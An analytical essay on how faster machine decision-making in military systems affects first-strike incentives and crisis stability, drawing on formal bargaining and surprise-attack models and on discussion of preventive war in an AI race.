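# Machine decision speed, first-strike incentives and the stability of military AI races

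## Decision time, human approval and crisis stability

Armed forces have let computers find, sort and track targets for decades, and in a few settings fire on them, in large part because computers are fast. A military has an advantage in *decision speed* when it gets from detecting something to ordering an action sooner than its opponent, regardless of how fast its missiles or aircraft travel. When rivals each hand more military decisions to machines because they fear being slower, they are in an *automation race*.

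In such a race, a side that can decide faster, or believes it can, may see a reason to attack first in a crisis. A government that recognizes this danger still has to choose whether to accept a slower system with a *human gate*, a point at which the machine must wait for a person's approval before it acts.

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, gave this worry its best-known wording. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, recalled in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Work had asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines' decisions are bad but faster. Better judgment doesn't help a commander if the fight ends before they can act on it, so one reckless adopter could pressure careful states to follow. Scharre compared this to high-frequency trading, where there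 is similar pressure to keep up with faster rivals.

In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) said that only people should decide when to use lethal force, except when a force under attack at machine speed needs a machine to protect it. His example was Israel's Iron Dome, a rocket defense that calculates where each incoming rocket will land and doesn't fire at those headed for empty ground. The Daily Herald reported that on another occasion he gave cyber and electronic warfare as examples. The exception covers any attack too fast for people to react to, however high the stakes, so it widens as weapons and software get faster.

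Work also guessed that authoritarian governments would drift toward full automation because they distrust their own people, and he cited a Soviet plan for a fully automatic system to find and strike targets. One plan is weak evidence for a general claim about authoritarian governments. But American officials who believe the claim will expect rivals to remove human approval whatever the United States does, and that expectation may be enough to keep a race going.

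### Where the time goes in an engagement

A ship's captain facing a missile and a president facing a nuclear alert go through the same five steps, on very different clocks.

| Step | Ship under missile attack | Nuclear alert | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Radar picks up the missile | Satellites, then ground radars, register a launch | Picking the signal out of clutter, but not the wait for the object to come into view |
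| Identifying | Crew checks that it is hostile and inbound | Officers check that the warning is real | Much of it, if the software is reliable |
| Deciding | Captain chooses whether to fire, and what | National leader chooses whether to retaliate | The preparation of options, or the whole step if nobody has to approve |
| Ordering | Command goes to the launcher | Orders go to missile crews, submarines and bombers | Routing and checking of messages |
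| Weapon flight | Interceptor flies to meet the missile | Missiles fly to their targets | Nothing, without a faster weapon |

Naval engineers have long treated reaction time and the interceptor's flight time as separate quantities. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article in the technical journal of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Ousborne counted reaction time from detection to the launch of the defending missile. More automation shortens that interval.

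The US Navy has recently carried out all five steps while defending against attacks in the Red Sea by the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US Fifth Fleet during the attacks, told CBS that about 75 seconds pass between a missile's launch and its impact. A destroyer's captain has 9 to 15 of those seconds to decide whether to shoot, as The Palestine Chronicle reported from the interview. The commander of the destroyer USS Carney told Task & Purpose that those seconds are spent checking whether the missile is inbound, whether it is within reach and whether the deck is clear of sailors.

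Low-flying missiles leave less time to decide. A US Navy call for research proposals, reposted by HigherGov, gives as little as 10 seconds between the moment a low hypersonic cruise missile clears the ship's radar horizon and the moment it hits. Cooper's captain could take all of that time to decide. Faster software cannot extend the range of a ship's radar beyond the horizon, but a radar on an aircraft could detect the missile earlier, and a related project summary on InKnowVation puts the resulting warning at 50 to 60 seconds. A better-placed sensor can therefore add more warning time than the 15 seconds, at most, saved by removing the captain.

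A nuclear alert leaves only minutes for a decision. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast takes far less. Detecting and checking the launch uses up part of that time. Much of the difficulty is in identifying a real attack. In 1983, a new satellite system showed Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet watch officer, five incoming American missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and correctly reported a malfunction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that software that recognized a launch sooner could give the person deciding more time, but that engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks for lack of real ones.

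When a rival decides faster, it launches sooner, though its missile takes just as long to arrive after launch. The earlier launch leaves a government less time beforehand to talk, wait or check.

Speeding up the steps around a person also changes that person's job. War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, argued that more sensors and autonomous systems will demand faster and more complex decisions from the people who remain in the sequence. The human step then looks like the bottleneck, which gives commanders a reason to automate it too. But a faster decision helps little if the order then has to pass through a slow network. Work similarly told Joint Force Quarterly (2017) that the aim was faster effects on the battlefield, not just faster decisions.

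### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, takes three phrases from the campaign group Human Rights Watch to describe how much control a person keeps. With a human *in* the loop, people select and engage the targets. With a human *on* the loop, the machine selects and engages targets, but a supervisor can override it. With a human *out* of the loop, the machine operates without a supervisor who can override it. The loop is a rough version of the military theorist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

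Only a system with a human in the loop requires a person's approval before it fires. Giving a supervisor a veto is a weaker safeguard because the machine fires unless somebody stops it, and the veto becomes less effective as the time to use it shrinks.

The Phalanx is the standard example of a weapon that must respond faster than a person can. It is a radar-guided 20-millimeter Gatling gun, first installed in 1980 as a warship's last layer of defense against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact sheet, it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire on a target, then assess whether the target has been destroyed, without outside help. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds of firing. *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a Navy article (Kunstmann, 2025), describes guns of this type as built to respond faster than humans can react.

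In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 kilometers an hour, fast enough to cover a mile in a little over five seconds. A sailor approving the shot at that range would have only that long to notice the request, understand it and respond, with no time for a second try. The ship also had longer-range defenses. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Military Times, 2024) reports that the official who confirmed the incident would not say why the crew relied on the Phalanx, the ship's last line of defense. According to Leys, the gun has an automatic setting because waiting for a crew member's approval could result in the loss of the ship.

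People still make a decision about the Phalanx, but they make it earlier, when they switch on the automatic mode. Ousborne recommended something similar for the whole ship, with operators managing their weapons through rules they set beforehand instead of trying to react to each threat in real time. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objected to phrases like "in the loop" partly because they draw attention to the computer and away from how people and computers work together. According to Leys, the board preferred to look at which tasks the person and the computer each handle at a given moment, since the split can change during a mission.

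The Phalanx is also an easy case because it shoots at something already attacking the ship, and bringing down an incoming missile does not start a war. Weapons that could start hostilities are harder cases. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre gives the example of troops in a standoff who are told to use force to defend themselves but not to start a war. A person can work with an order that vague, but Scharre is not sure that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way.

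### Crisis stability and the forces behind it

*Crisis stability* means that neither side gains by attacking first out of fear that the other is about to attack. Horowitz describes a stable crisis as one in which two states that both want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike. War can still start, but only if a government deliberately chooses it.

A large *first-strike advantage* upsets this. The advantage is the difference between a state's prospects if it attacks first and its prospects if its rival does. If two air forces park their aircraft in the open, whichever attacks first destroys the other on the ground. Both know this, so each has reason to suspect the other of planning an attack, even if neither wants a war. A war that a state starts because its enemy seems about to attack is a *preemptive war*. In a *preventive war*, a state attacks because it expects its enemy to become stronger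 later.

Arms race stability, unlike crisis stability, concerns what states build over years and whether one side's purchases lead the other to buy more. A crisis plays out over days or hours with the weapons states already have. States that compete to build well-hidden submarines may spend enormous sums and still have no reason to shoot first. Two states with small, exposed forces may buy nothing for a decade and be in grave danger in their first confrontation.

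A nuclear state can tolerate waiting if it has a *second-strike capability*, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. States usually rely on submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers, because an attacker would struggle to find them all. In his 2015 speech, Work drew on the political scientist John Mearsheimer and included such a deterrent in his definition of a great power.

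Governments that doubt their nuclear forces would survive an attack have two quick options. *Launch on warning* means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads can destroy them in their silos. *Pre-delegation* means authorizing subordinates or machines in advance to use weapons, so that an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by killing the leadership or cutting its communications. Both make it harder to satisfy what nuclear planners call the always/never dilemma, the requirement that weapons always work on a valid order and never without one. Under launch on warning, a decision that could start a nuclear war depends on the accuracy of a sensor and a few minutes of thought. Pre-delegation increases the number of people or machines that can make that decision.

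The United States considered pre-delegating nuclear authority far down the chain of command. Work recalled a 1956 plan to give battalion commanders release authority over the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon, and called it "a scary thought". According to Horowitz, most accounts hold that the Soviet Perimeter system would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, but experts disagree about whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. A Phalanx in automatic mode is also a form of pre-delegation, though a mistake would do far less harm.

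*Introduction* (2026), which opens the journal roundtable to which Horowitz contributed, lists both shortcuts among the ways states might respond to new threats to their nuclear forces, and warns that the shortcuts could reduce stability further. In Horowitz's view, a state that fears losing a fast conventional war before its leaders have time for a reasoned decision may also adopt the shortcuts, even if nobody has yet threatened its missiles.

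The *security dilemma* underlies all of this. When a state takes steps to protect itself, its rivals become less safe and respond in kind, and all of them end up spending more without feeling safer. The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is whether the available technology makes attacking easier or harder than defending. Automation fits this pattern closely, because a navy that sets its missile defenses to automatic also makes its ships safer to send forward, and its rival sees a fleet that can attack with less fear of retaliation. The rival also can't easily tell from outside whether a person still approves each shot, because the same gun can fire with or without that approval.

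### Two linked choices

In an automation race, each state first decides in peacetime whether to keep requiring human approval. In a crisis, perhaps years later, it decides whether to strike or wait, with the systems that resulted from its earlier decision.

If two states both require human approval for an attack, each knows that the other needs time to decide, so each can take time as well. If one of them drops the requirement, it can attack before the other has finished deliberating. If a strike in that interval would destroy much of the slower state's force, the faster state has a motive to launch it. The slower state knows this, so it has a motive to strike first, which can be as strong as the faster state's. If both drop the requirement, neither has a speed advantage, but both have less time to catch a false alarm.

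Expectations about a future crisis also affect peacetime choices. A government that expects to lose a future war because human approval is slow has reason to remove the approval requirement now. Some governments might want to remove it whatever their rivals did, and their promises to keep it would then mean little. Others would keep it as long as they trusted their rivals to do the same, and for them the obstacle is mistrust, which better information could reduce. Work sounded like an official in this second group who no longer trusted his country's rivals to keep theirs.

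A state can automate heavily and still gain no first-strike advantage, because its rival's submarines would survive however fast it decides. Two states with every human approval gate in place can still frighten each other into war, as in the example of the parked aircraft. Formal models of first strikes show how large the advantage must be to outweigh the losses from fighting.

In a *flash war*, automated systems on both sides would react to each other and start or escalate fighting before people could intervene. Nobody would need to choose to strike. The governments involved would only have decided, in peacetime, to let the machines act without human approval. The name comes from flash crashes, in which trading algorithms have sent markets tumbling within minutes. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but battlefields have no equivalent, as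 Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) observes.

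## How an advantage from striking first can lead to war

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep. Two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end could agree on those terms beforehand and avoid the fighting. An attacker's expectation of winning is therefore not enough to explain an attack. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) looked for reasons why sensible leaders might still fail to reach such a deal, and he found two convincing. One is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. The other is that they may have no way of holding each other to a promise, even if they understand each other perfectly.

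A first-strike advantage makes promises not to attack hard to trust. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's word. Expecting to meet again doesn't solve the problem, because the one who is shot can't punish the other for cheating.

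### When no settlement enforces itself

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A settlement gives A a share x and leaves B the rest, while the winner of a war takes the whole territory. A wins with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if B does. War reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B.

A can expect p_f − c_A from attacking, so it respects the settlement only if x is larger than that. B can expect 1 − p_s − c_B from attacking, so it respects the settlement only if its own share, 1 − x, is larger. B's condition sets a ceiling on what A can hold, and A's condition sets a floor:

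p_f − c_A < x < p_s + c_B

The first-strike advantage is p_f − p_s, and the two states together would lose c_A + c_B by fighting. If the advantage is larger than the losses, at least one state would gain by attacking wherever they drew the border, so no value of x would keep both from attacking.

| Case | p_f | p_s | Cost to each side | A attacks if its share is below | B attacks if A's share is above | Stable settlements |
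|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small advantage | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | From 0.50 to 0.55 |
| Large advantage | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | None |
| Large advantage, nuclear costs | 0.70 | 0.40 | 2.00 | −1.30 | 2.40 | Any division |

With the small advantage, both states would respect any border within a narrow band. With the large one, a border at 0.55 gives both a reason to attack, even though both would prefer that border to the war that follows. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, stresses this point because readers easily take Fearon to mean that a big enough advantage leaves nothing to agree on. As long as fighting is costly, some agreement is better for both sides than war, even if it is only a lottery with the same odds as the war. But the states have no way to stop each other from breaking it.

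In the nuclear row, each side would lose cities, and its losses would be twice the value of the territory. Good timing can't raise A's chance of winning by more than 1, so it can't gain A more than the territory's full value. There is therefore always room for a settlement when the two sides' combined losses exceed that value.

In this model, each state weighs the cost of a war *that it starts*. If A could destroy nearly all of B's missiles on the ground, starting a war would cost A much less, and A would be more likely to win. The bargaining range could then close again. The high cost of nuclear war therefore keeps the peace in this model only while each side expects the other to be able to retaliate.

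In this model, faster decisions make a crisis less stable only if they widen the gap between striking first and striking second, or reduce the losses from attacking. Suppose new software helps A equally whether it attacks or defends, raising 0.60 to 0.70 and 0.45 to 0.55. The stable range moves to between 0.60 and 0.65 but stays the same width. A is stronger and can demand more, but neither side has a new reason to strike first.

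Fearon doubted that the extreme case, with no stable settlement, explains many wars. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have believed strongly in the value of attacking first, yet they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of stable settlements. If only borders between 0.50 and 0.55 will hold, a small misjudgment or a bluff that goes too far can push the two sides outside that range.

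Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan might have won concessions by proving its strength, but as Fearon points out, explaining how it planned to win would have given Russia the chance to prepare. A state whose advantage lies in fast software would face the same problem, since a convincing demonstration might show its rival how to counter the software.

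### Cheaper attacks and more decisive wars

People often speak of an offensive advantage when they mean only that attacking costs little. Fearon showed that a low cost of attack doesn't create a commitment problem by itself. Suppose A wins half the time whoever starts the war, and uncrewed weapons cut the cost of launching one to 0.02 of the disputed territory's value for either side. A then prefers peace if it gets more than 0.48 of the territory, and B prefers peace if A gets less than 0.52. The range of borders that both sides accept is now very narrow, but it disappears only if attacking costs nothing. Replacing soldiers with machines could therefore make settlements more fragile without giving either side a reason to strike first.

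More decisive weapons can even discourage war. Some technologies make total victory and total defeat more likely, and a stalemate or a small border change less likely. A government that cares most about survival would find an even chance of conquest or ruin much worse than an even chance of gaining or losing one province. Fearon argued that this kind of offensive advantage lowers the value of war for such a government and widens the range of settlements it will accept. If people expected automated forces to settle a war within hours, cautious leaders might have more reason to avoid one, while leaders confident of winning would have more reason to fight.

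### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In Fearon's model, each side knows exactly what the other would gain by attacking, but governments in a crisis usually have to guess. Working at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The analysis also appears in Schelling (1960), *The Strategy of Conflict*, where it opens with a homeowner who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and so on.

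Each state chooses whether to strike or wait. Peace counts as zero loss. A state loses F if it strikes first at a rival that was going to wait, S if it waits and its rival strikes, and B if both strike at once. The chance that the rival will attack is q.

- Striking costs qB + (1 − q)F on average.
- Waiting costs qS on average.

Striking is the better choice when qB + (1 − q)F is less than qS, which happens when the state puts the chance of attack, q, above F/(F + S − B). In a footnote, Schelling gives an equivalent rule that compares the loss from mistakenly attacking with the loss from mistakenly failing to attack.

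Suppose the losses are 20 for F, 100 for S and 60 for B. The threshold is then 20/60, so the state waits unless it thinks an attack is more than one-third likely. If the loss from being caught by surprise (S) rises to 140 and the loss from striking first (F) falls to 10, the threshold drops to 10/90, or one-ninth. A government that would have waited at a 30 percent risk of attack would now strike at 12 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones for any pair of states, but they show that a state can become much more willing to attack without becoming more hostile.

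Schelling also asked whether a small risk of attack by one side would alarm the other, whose alarm would then increase the danger to the first. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking for no good reason, perhaps through madness or a technical accident, and let both players know both chances. In this model, the risks don't compound in that way. Either they stay exactly as they were, or both sides attack with certainty.

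In his example, a player has reason to strike first only if the chance that the other will attack exceeds one-half. If each player has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, both can see that the other has no reason to preempt, so the risk of attack doesn't rise any further. If one player's chance is 80 percent and the other's is 20, the calmer player attacks in self-defense, and the more dangerous player, foreseeing this, attacks too.

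The same analysis implies that a state can be better off if it is visibly bad at surprise attack, because its rival then has less to fear and less reason to strike first. Schelling argued that a state could benefit from paying to improve its enemy's alert system. He compared this to a business partner who buys the other a padlock for their shared vault so that they can trust each other enough to trade. On this reasoning, a government that gains the ability to attack faster than its rival can respond may make itself less safe.

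### How false alarms bring the spiral back

Two rivals can increase each other's fear of attack if they rely on imperfect warning systems. Any such system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given budget, tuning it to reduce one error usually increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will retaliate on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

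Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each side's chance of attacking in a crisis is 2 percent plus half of the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Both chances settle at 4 percent. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 20 percent. If each adds the full amount, both keep rising. This pattern follows Schelling's result that the outcome depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

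Schelling described cases in which two similar states would do better with no warning systems, because they would no longer launch on false alarms. He also argued that they would struggle to agree on any measure short of that, because a rival can see a radar station but not the rule for how much evidence justifies an attack, which exists only in somebody's instructions. Moving the rule into software doesn't make it easier for a rival to see.

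This second model describes automated systems better than the burglar story does. An engineer has to choose in advance what level of evidence triggers a response, and a nervous government can have that level lowered. Better sensors could help by reducing both kinds of error at once. But Schelling warned that some improvements in warning systems lead their owners to accept more false alarms than before, so better technology doesn't guarantee a calmer crisis.

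Fearon was skeptical of reciprocal fear, because two states that each want to attack only when the other does should be able to avoid war by talking. He also noted that an earlier paper by Powell had denied that the spiral could arise between rational rivals. Schelling's first model supports the skeptics up to a point, because its players could see each other's true risk of attacking, which real governments often can't do.

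### A cascade of fearful states

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) describes what can happen when only a government itself knows how willing it is to attack. A few governments are true aggressors that would attack even a rival certain to stay peaceful. The rest are security-seekers, which prefer peace but would rather strike first than be struck.

Suppose, for example, that a state wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.2 if it strikes second, and that war costs each side 0.28. Each government also has a private cost of attacking, perhaps political or moral, that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.29. About 7 percent of possible governments have private costs so low that they attack whatever they expect the other side to do.

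The governments next most willing to attack would leave a peaceful rival alone, but a 7 percent chance of meeting an aggressor is enough to make them attack too. Now about 14 percent of governments will attack, which frightens a slightly more reluctant group into attacking, and the figure rises to 20 percent. After about twenty rounds of this reasoning, every possible government attacks, so war is certain even though 93 percent of them wanted peace. The rounds take no time, since each government can work through them all before doing anything.

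This result is stronger than Fearon's. With the same numbers, if governments could see each other's private costs, nearly nine pairs in ten could accept an even split of the territory. For these pairs, the advantage from striking first is large enough to make them attack only when they don't know each other's costs.

The result holds only if governments are quite uncertain about each other and none is so averse to attacking that it would hold back even when it expected an attack. With enough governments that averse, the cascade would stop before it reached everyone. How often real governments are caught in such a trap is a historical question, and Fearon thought that preemptive motives had been rarer than preventive ones.

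Baliga and Sjöström also examine several ways to avoid war. In one version, each government first decides whether to mobilize, and a government that doesn't mobilize can't attack. With the numbers above, some of the most peaceful governments would choose not to mobilize as long as fewer than about half of all governments were aggressors. Their restraint is a believable signal because it leaves them open to attack. But it also makes mobilizing look more hostile, and if two security-seekers both mobilize out of caution, they go to war. A human gate could be a similar signal of restraint if a rival could verify it.

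Non-binding talks can help prevent war. Baliga and Sjöström show that the most peaceful governments can sometimes identify each other by exchanging friendly messages, if aggressors are rare enough. Aggressors also send friendly messages, so trusting a friendly message is still risky. Governments between these two extremes prefer to send tough messages, because they can then learn from the exchange how the other side is likely to act and do the same. A binding treaty proposed by a mediator would work better, since each side would give up its attack only if the other did.

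### When aggression provokes a rival and when it deters one

Aggression by one side doesn't necessarily make the other more aggressive, though it has in every case discussed so far. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) shows this with a model of two states that dispute a territory. Either state can challenge the other by sending in troops that it can't easily withdraw. If only one does so, the other has to give way or fight, and if both do, they fight.

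When war would bring only small losses and moving first gives a large advantage, the worst position for a state is to hold still while its rival advances. Each state then wants to do what it expects the other to do, so expecting aggression makes it more aggressive and reassurance makes it less so.

When war would be very damaging, a state that expects its rival to advance would rather give way than fight. One side's aggression then discourages the other's, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Looking tough can work because the other side may back down, but if both sides try it, war can follow.

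A bigger first-mover advantage makes waiting more dangerous against an aggressive rival, but it also makes attacking more profitable against a peaceful one, so it isn't obvious that it should push states from one pattern into the other. Baliga and Sjöström find that the danger matters more if each additional piece of land is worth less to a state than the last, because losing territory it already has then hurts more than gaining the same amount helps.

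In their model, war can also become more costly without becoming rarer. When the cost of war is fairly low, raising it makes each side willing to concede more, which makes grabbing territory more tempting. A further rise reduces the number of challenges only when the cost is already very high.

Baliga and Sjöström place nuclear powers with second-strike capabilities in the second pattern, since nuclear war is hugely destructive and moving first gains little. They recall that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told an American visitor that Berlin wasn't worth a war to either country, but that the Americans were the ones who would have to cross a frontier. Khrushchev wanted Soviet threats to make the West back down, and he didn't expect it to respond with threats of its own.

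Suppose a navy announces that its ships will return fire automatically. Its rival may decide to fire earlier if war would do little damage and the first salvo would be decisive, or keep its distance if war would be ruinous and the first salvo would settle little. Because the same announcement can have opposite effects, nobody can judge whether a faster system is provocative without also knowing how much damage a war would do and what the first strike would achieve.

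In earlier work that the 2017 paper summarizes, Baliga and Sjöström found that outside extremists can set off a spiral of fear with hostile messages, but only when aggression provokes aggression. When aggression deters, outside pacifists can prevent a conflict by persuading one side to back down.

### From preemptive to preventive war

A preventive war is fought out of fear of a rival's future strength, and it can begin even without a crisis. Powell showed that preventive and preemptive wars nevertheless have the same underlying cause, a large and rapid shift in power that no promise can offset.

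If a state is weak now but will soon be strong, its rival could attack while it still has the upper hand. The rising state would gladly offer generous terms to prevent this, since war would harm it too. But some of those terms are promises about the future, and the rising state will want to renegotiate them once it is strong. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight now.

Powell worked out when this bargain breaks down. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and both sides care enough about the future, war follows when

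(shift in the chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d

If war destroys 20 percent of the value, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in a state's chance of winning is enough to cause war. In a preventive war, the shift comes from something like faster economic growth or a new weapon. In a preemptive war, it comes from continuing to bargain, because a state that waits another day gives up the chance to strike first to its rival. The shift is then p_f − p_s, the first-strike advantage in Fearon's model, and it leads to war at the same threshold as in that model.

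The formula also has a limit like the one in the nuclear example. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, the shift would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Rational states in this model never start a war that destructive, however soon they fear the shift will come.

A preventive war allows more time for decisions than a preemptive one. In a preemptive war, the advantage may disappear if the other side moves within hours, so each government has to guess what the other is about to do. A state that fears long-term decline can choose when to attack, and better information about the enemy's immediate plans won't necessarily reassure it. It could be certain that its rival does not intend to attack this year and still worry about a later year when the rival can dictate terms.

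Preventive motives seem to have been more common. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. An automation race could create such motives without any crisis. If one state expects its rival to field a much faster command system in three years, it may worry about a shift in power long before the rival can use the system against it.

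Powell adds that an arms race can also lead to war when a state expects deterrence to work but can't afford to maintain it. He cites a 1953 letter from President Dwight Eisenhower to his secretary of state. Eisenhower worried that the United States would have to be ready at every moment to inflict greater losses than the Soviet Union could, and that paying for this indefinitely would "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether to start the war at the best available moment. An automation race also requires states to pay for permanent readiness at high speed, although software may be cheaper than the bombers and missiles of the 1950s.

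### Attacking a rival that leads in AI

The race to build more capable AI makes the preventive problem especially severe. A government that falls behind may fear that its rival will soon have AI far more capable than any human and could use it to overpower every other country, even if it doesn't think the rival's weapons are faster today. In Powell's terms, this would be an extremely large expected shift in power. The rival can promise not to abuse its lead, but nobody could enforce the promise once it had that lead.

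In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that this fear could lead to a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as science fiction. An attacker might be unable to eliminate the rival's program. The two leading countries, the United States and China, also both have nuclear weapons. The first reason will hold only while policymakers remain unconvinced. The nuclear one is stronger, because a full nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what either country hoped to protect.

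A government could try a smaller attack, such as sabotage or a limited strike on data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states could deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening attacks of this kind. A RAND researcher's essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. It would also be hard to decide when to attack, because a model that improves a little every month gives no warning as clear as a missile on a launch pad.

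Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be greatest if a rival's AI were clearly speeding up its own development, because the loss of power would then look huge and imminent. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, so leaders might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Powell's limit doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a war that a state chooses to fight, and a government that orders sabotage may be accepting only a small chance of escalation. Leaders who think the alternative is permanent defeat can find a 5 percent risk of catastrophe tolerable.

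The incentive to strike first depends heavily on whether a lead in AI would remove a rival's ability to retaliate. James Fearon argues in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even AI able to match people across most tasks will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a country that falls behind keeps its deterrent and has much less to fear from waiting. But a government that wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail has the same incentive to attack as one that is correct. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the long period of uncertainty before such AI arrives is a major source of danger because it makes miscalculation more likely.

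The size of the prize also affects whether states race at all. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modeled two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or pause. When the two are nearly level and the winner gains a great deal, both race, even if they think the race will probably end badly. If they fear strongly enough that they will lose control of the AI, each does better by pausing. A smaller prize lowers the level of fear at which pausing becomes rational. It would also weaken the case for a preventive attack, because power would shift less if a rival won the race.

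These fears could most easily combine with an ordinary military crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A government might enter such a crisis because it worried about the balance of power years ahead. Once ships and aircraft faced each other, it would also have to worry about who would fire first.

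## The case that machine speed makes crises unstable

Warnings about fast military AI often combine two claims that need different evidence. One is that speed gives leaders a reason to attack deliberately, because whoever waits may lose before they can respond. The other is that speed causes escalation nobody chose, as in a flash war.

In *Strategic Stability in a Rapidly Changing World* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), the political scientist Harold Trinkunas similarly separates the calculated use of nuclear weapons from accidental or inadvertent escalation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe escalation as accidental when a state does something it never meant to do, perhaps because a weapon malfunctions. They describe it as inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but doesn't realize that it has crossed a line its rival will fight over.

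Altmann and Sauer, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), warn of both deliberate attack and unwanted escalation, and want a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Horowitz examines both dangers in *When Speed Kills* (2019), with some reservations about deliberate attack. Scharre writes mostly about wars that move too fast for the people in charge of them to keep up. James Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), expects AI to change little by itself, but worries that by speeding up war and leaving less time for decisions, it will make other advanced weapons more destabilizing and inadvertent escalation more likely.

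### Losing before one can respond

Altmann and Sauer argue that three features of drone swarms combine to give states a strong incentive to launch a deliberate first strike. Uncrewed weapons keep soldiers out of danger, which makes using force politically easier. They can also be cheap and disposable, like the 103 small Perdix drones that the Pentagon flew as a swarm in 2016. And a swarm can attack from many directions at once, which makes it hard to stop. Small drones carry little explosive, but they could still kill political leaders or damage sensitive equipment. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of this is radically new on its own.

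Attacking with swarms risks fewer soldiers and less money, whichever side moves first. In Fearon's model, lower losses from attacking make settlements more fragile but give neither side a reason to hurry. The argument for striking first therefore depends on swarms being hard to stop and on the attack destroying much of the victim's own force. If the victim's swarms survive, the victim can hit back with weapons that are just as hard to stop.

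Fast forces may meet that condition if they depend on a central computer network. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, summarizes political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider's argument that such a network gives both sides a reason to strike first. The rival can gain a great deal by disabling the network early, and because the owner expects this, it has reason to use its forces while they still work. A more dispersed network reduces the pressure on both sides because it can keep running after losing some of its parts.

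Horowitz described the same fear in a seminar summarized in *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner, but can also make it lose sooner. In Schelling's terms, the fear of losing sooner lowers the threshold for striking first.

### Algorithms that nobody has tested against each other

Suppose two rivals deploy swarms close to each other during a severe crisis. Altmann and Sauer point out that a swarm might be destroyed if it waits too long, so it would have to evade or shoot back within a fraction of a second of any sign of attack. Its software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or a drone's harmless swerve for an attack. If one swarm fires, the other detects a real attack and fires too, and both are fighting before either government knows why.

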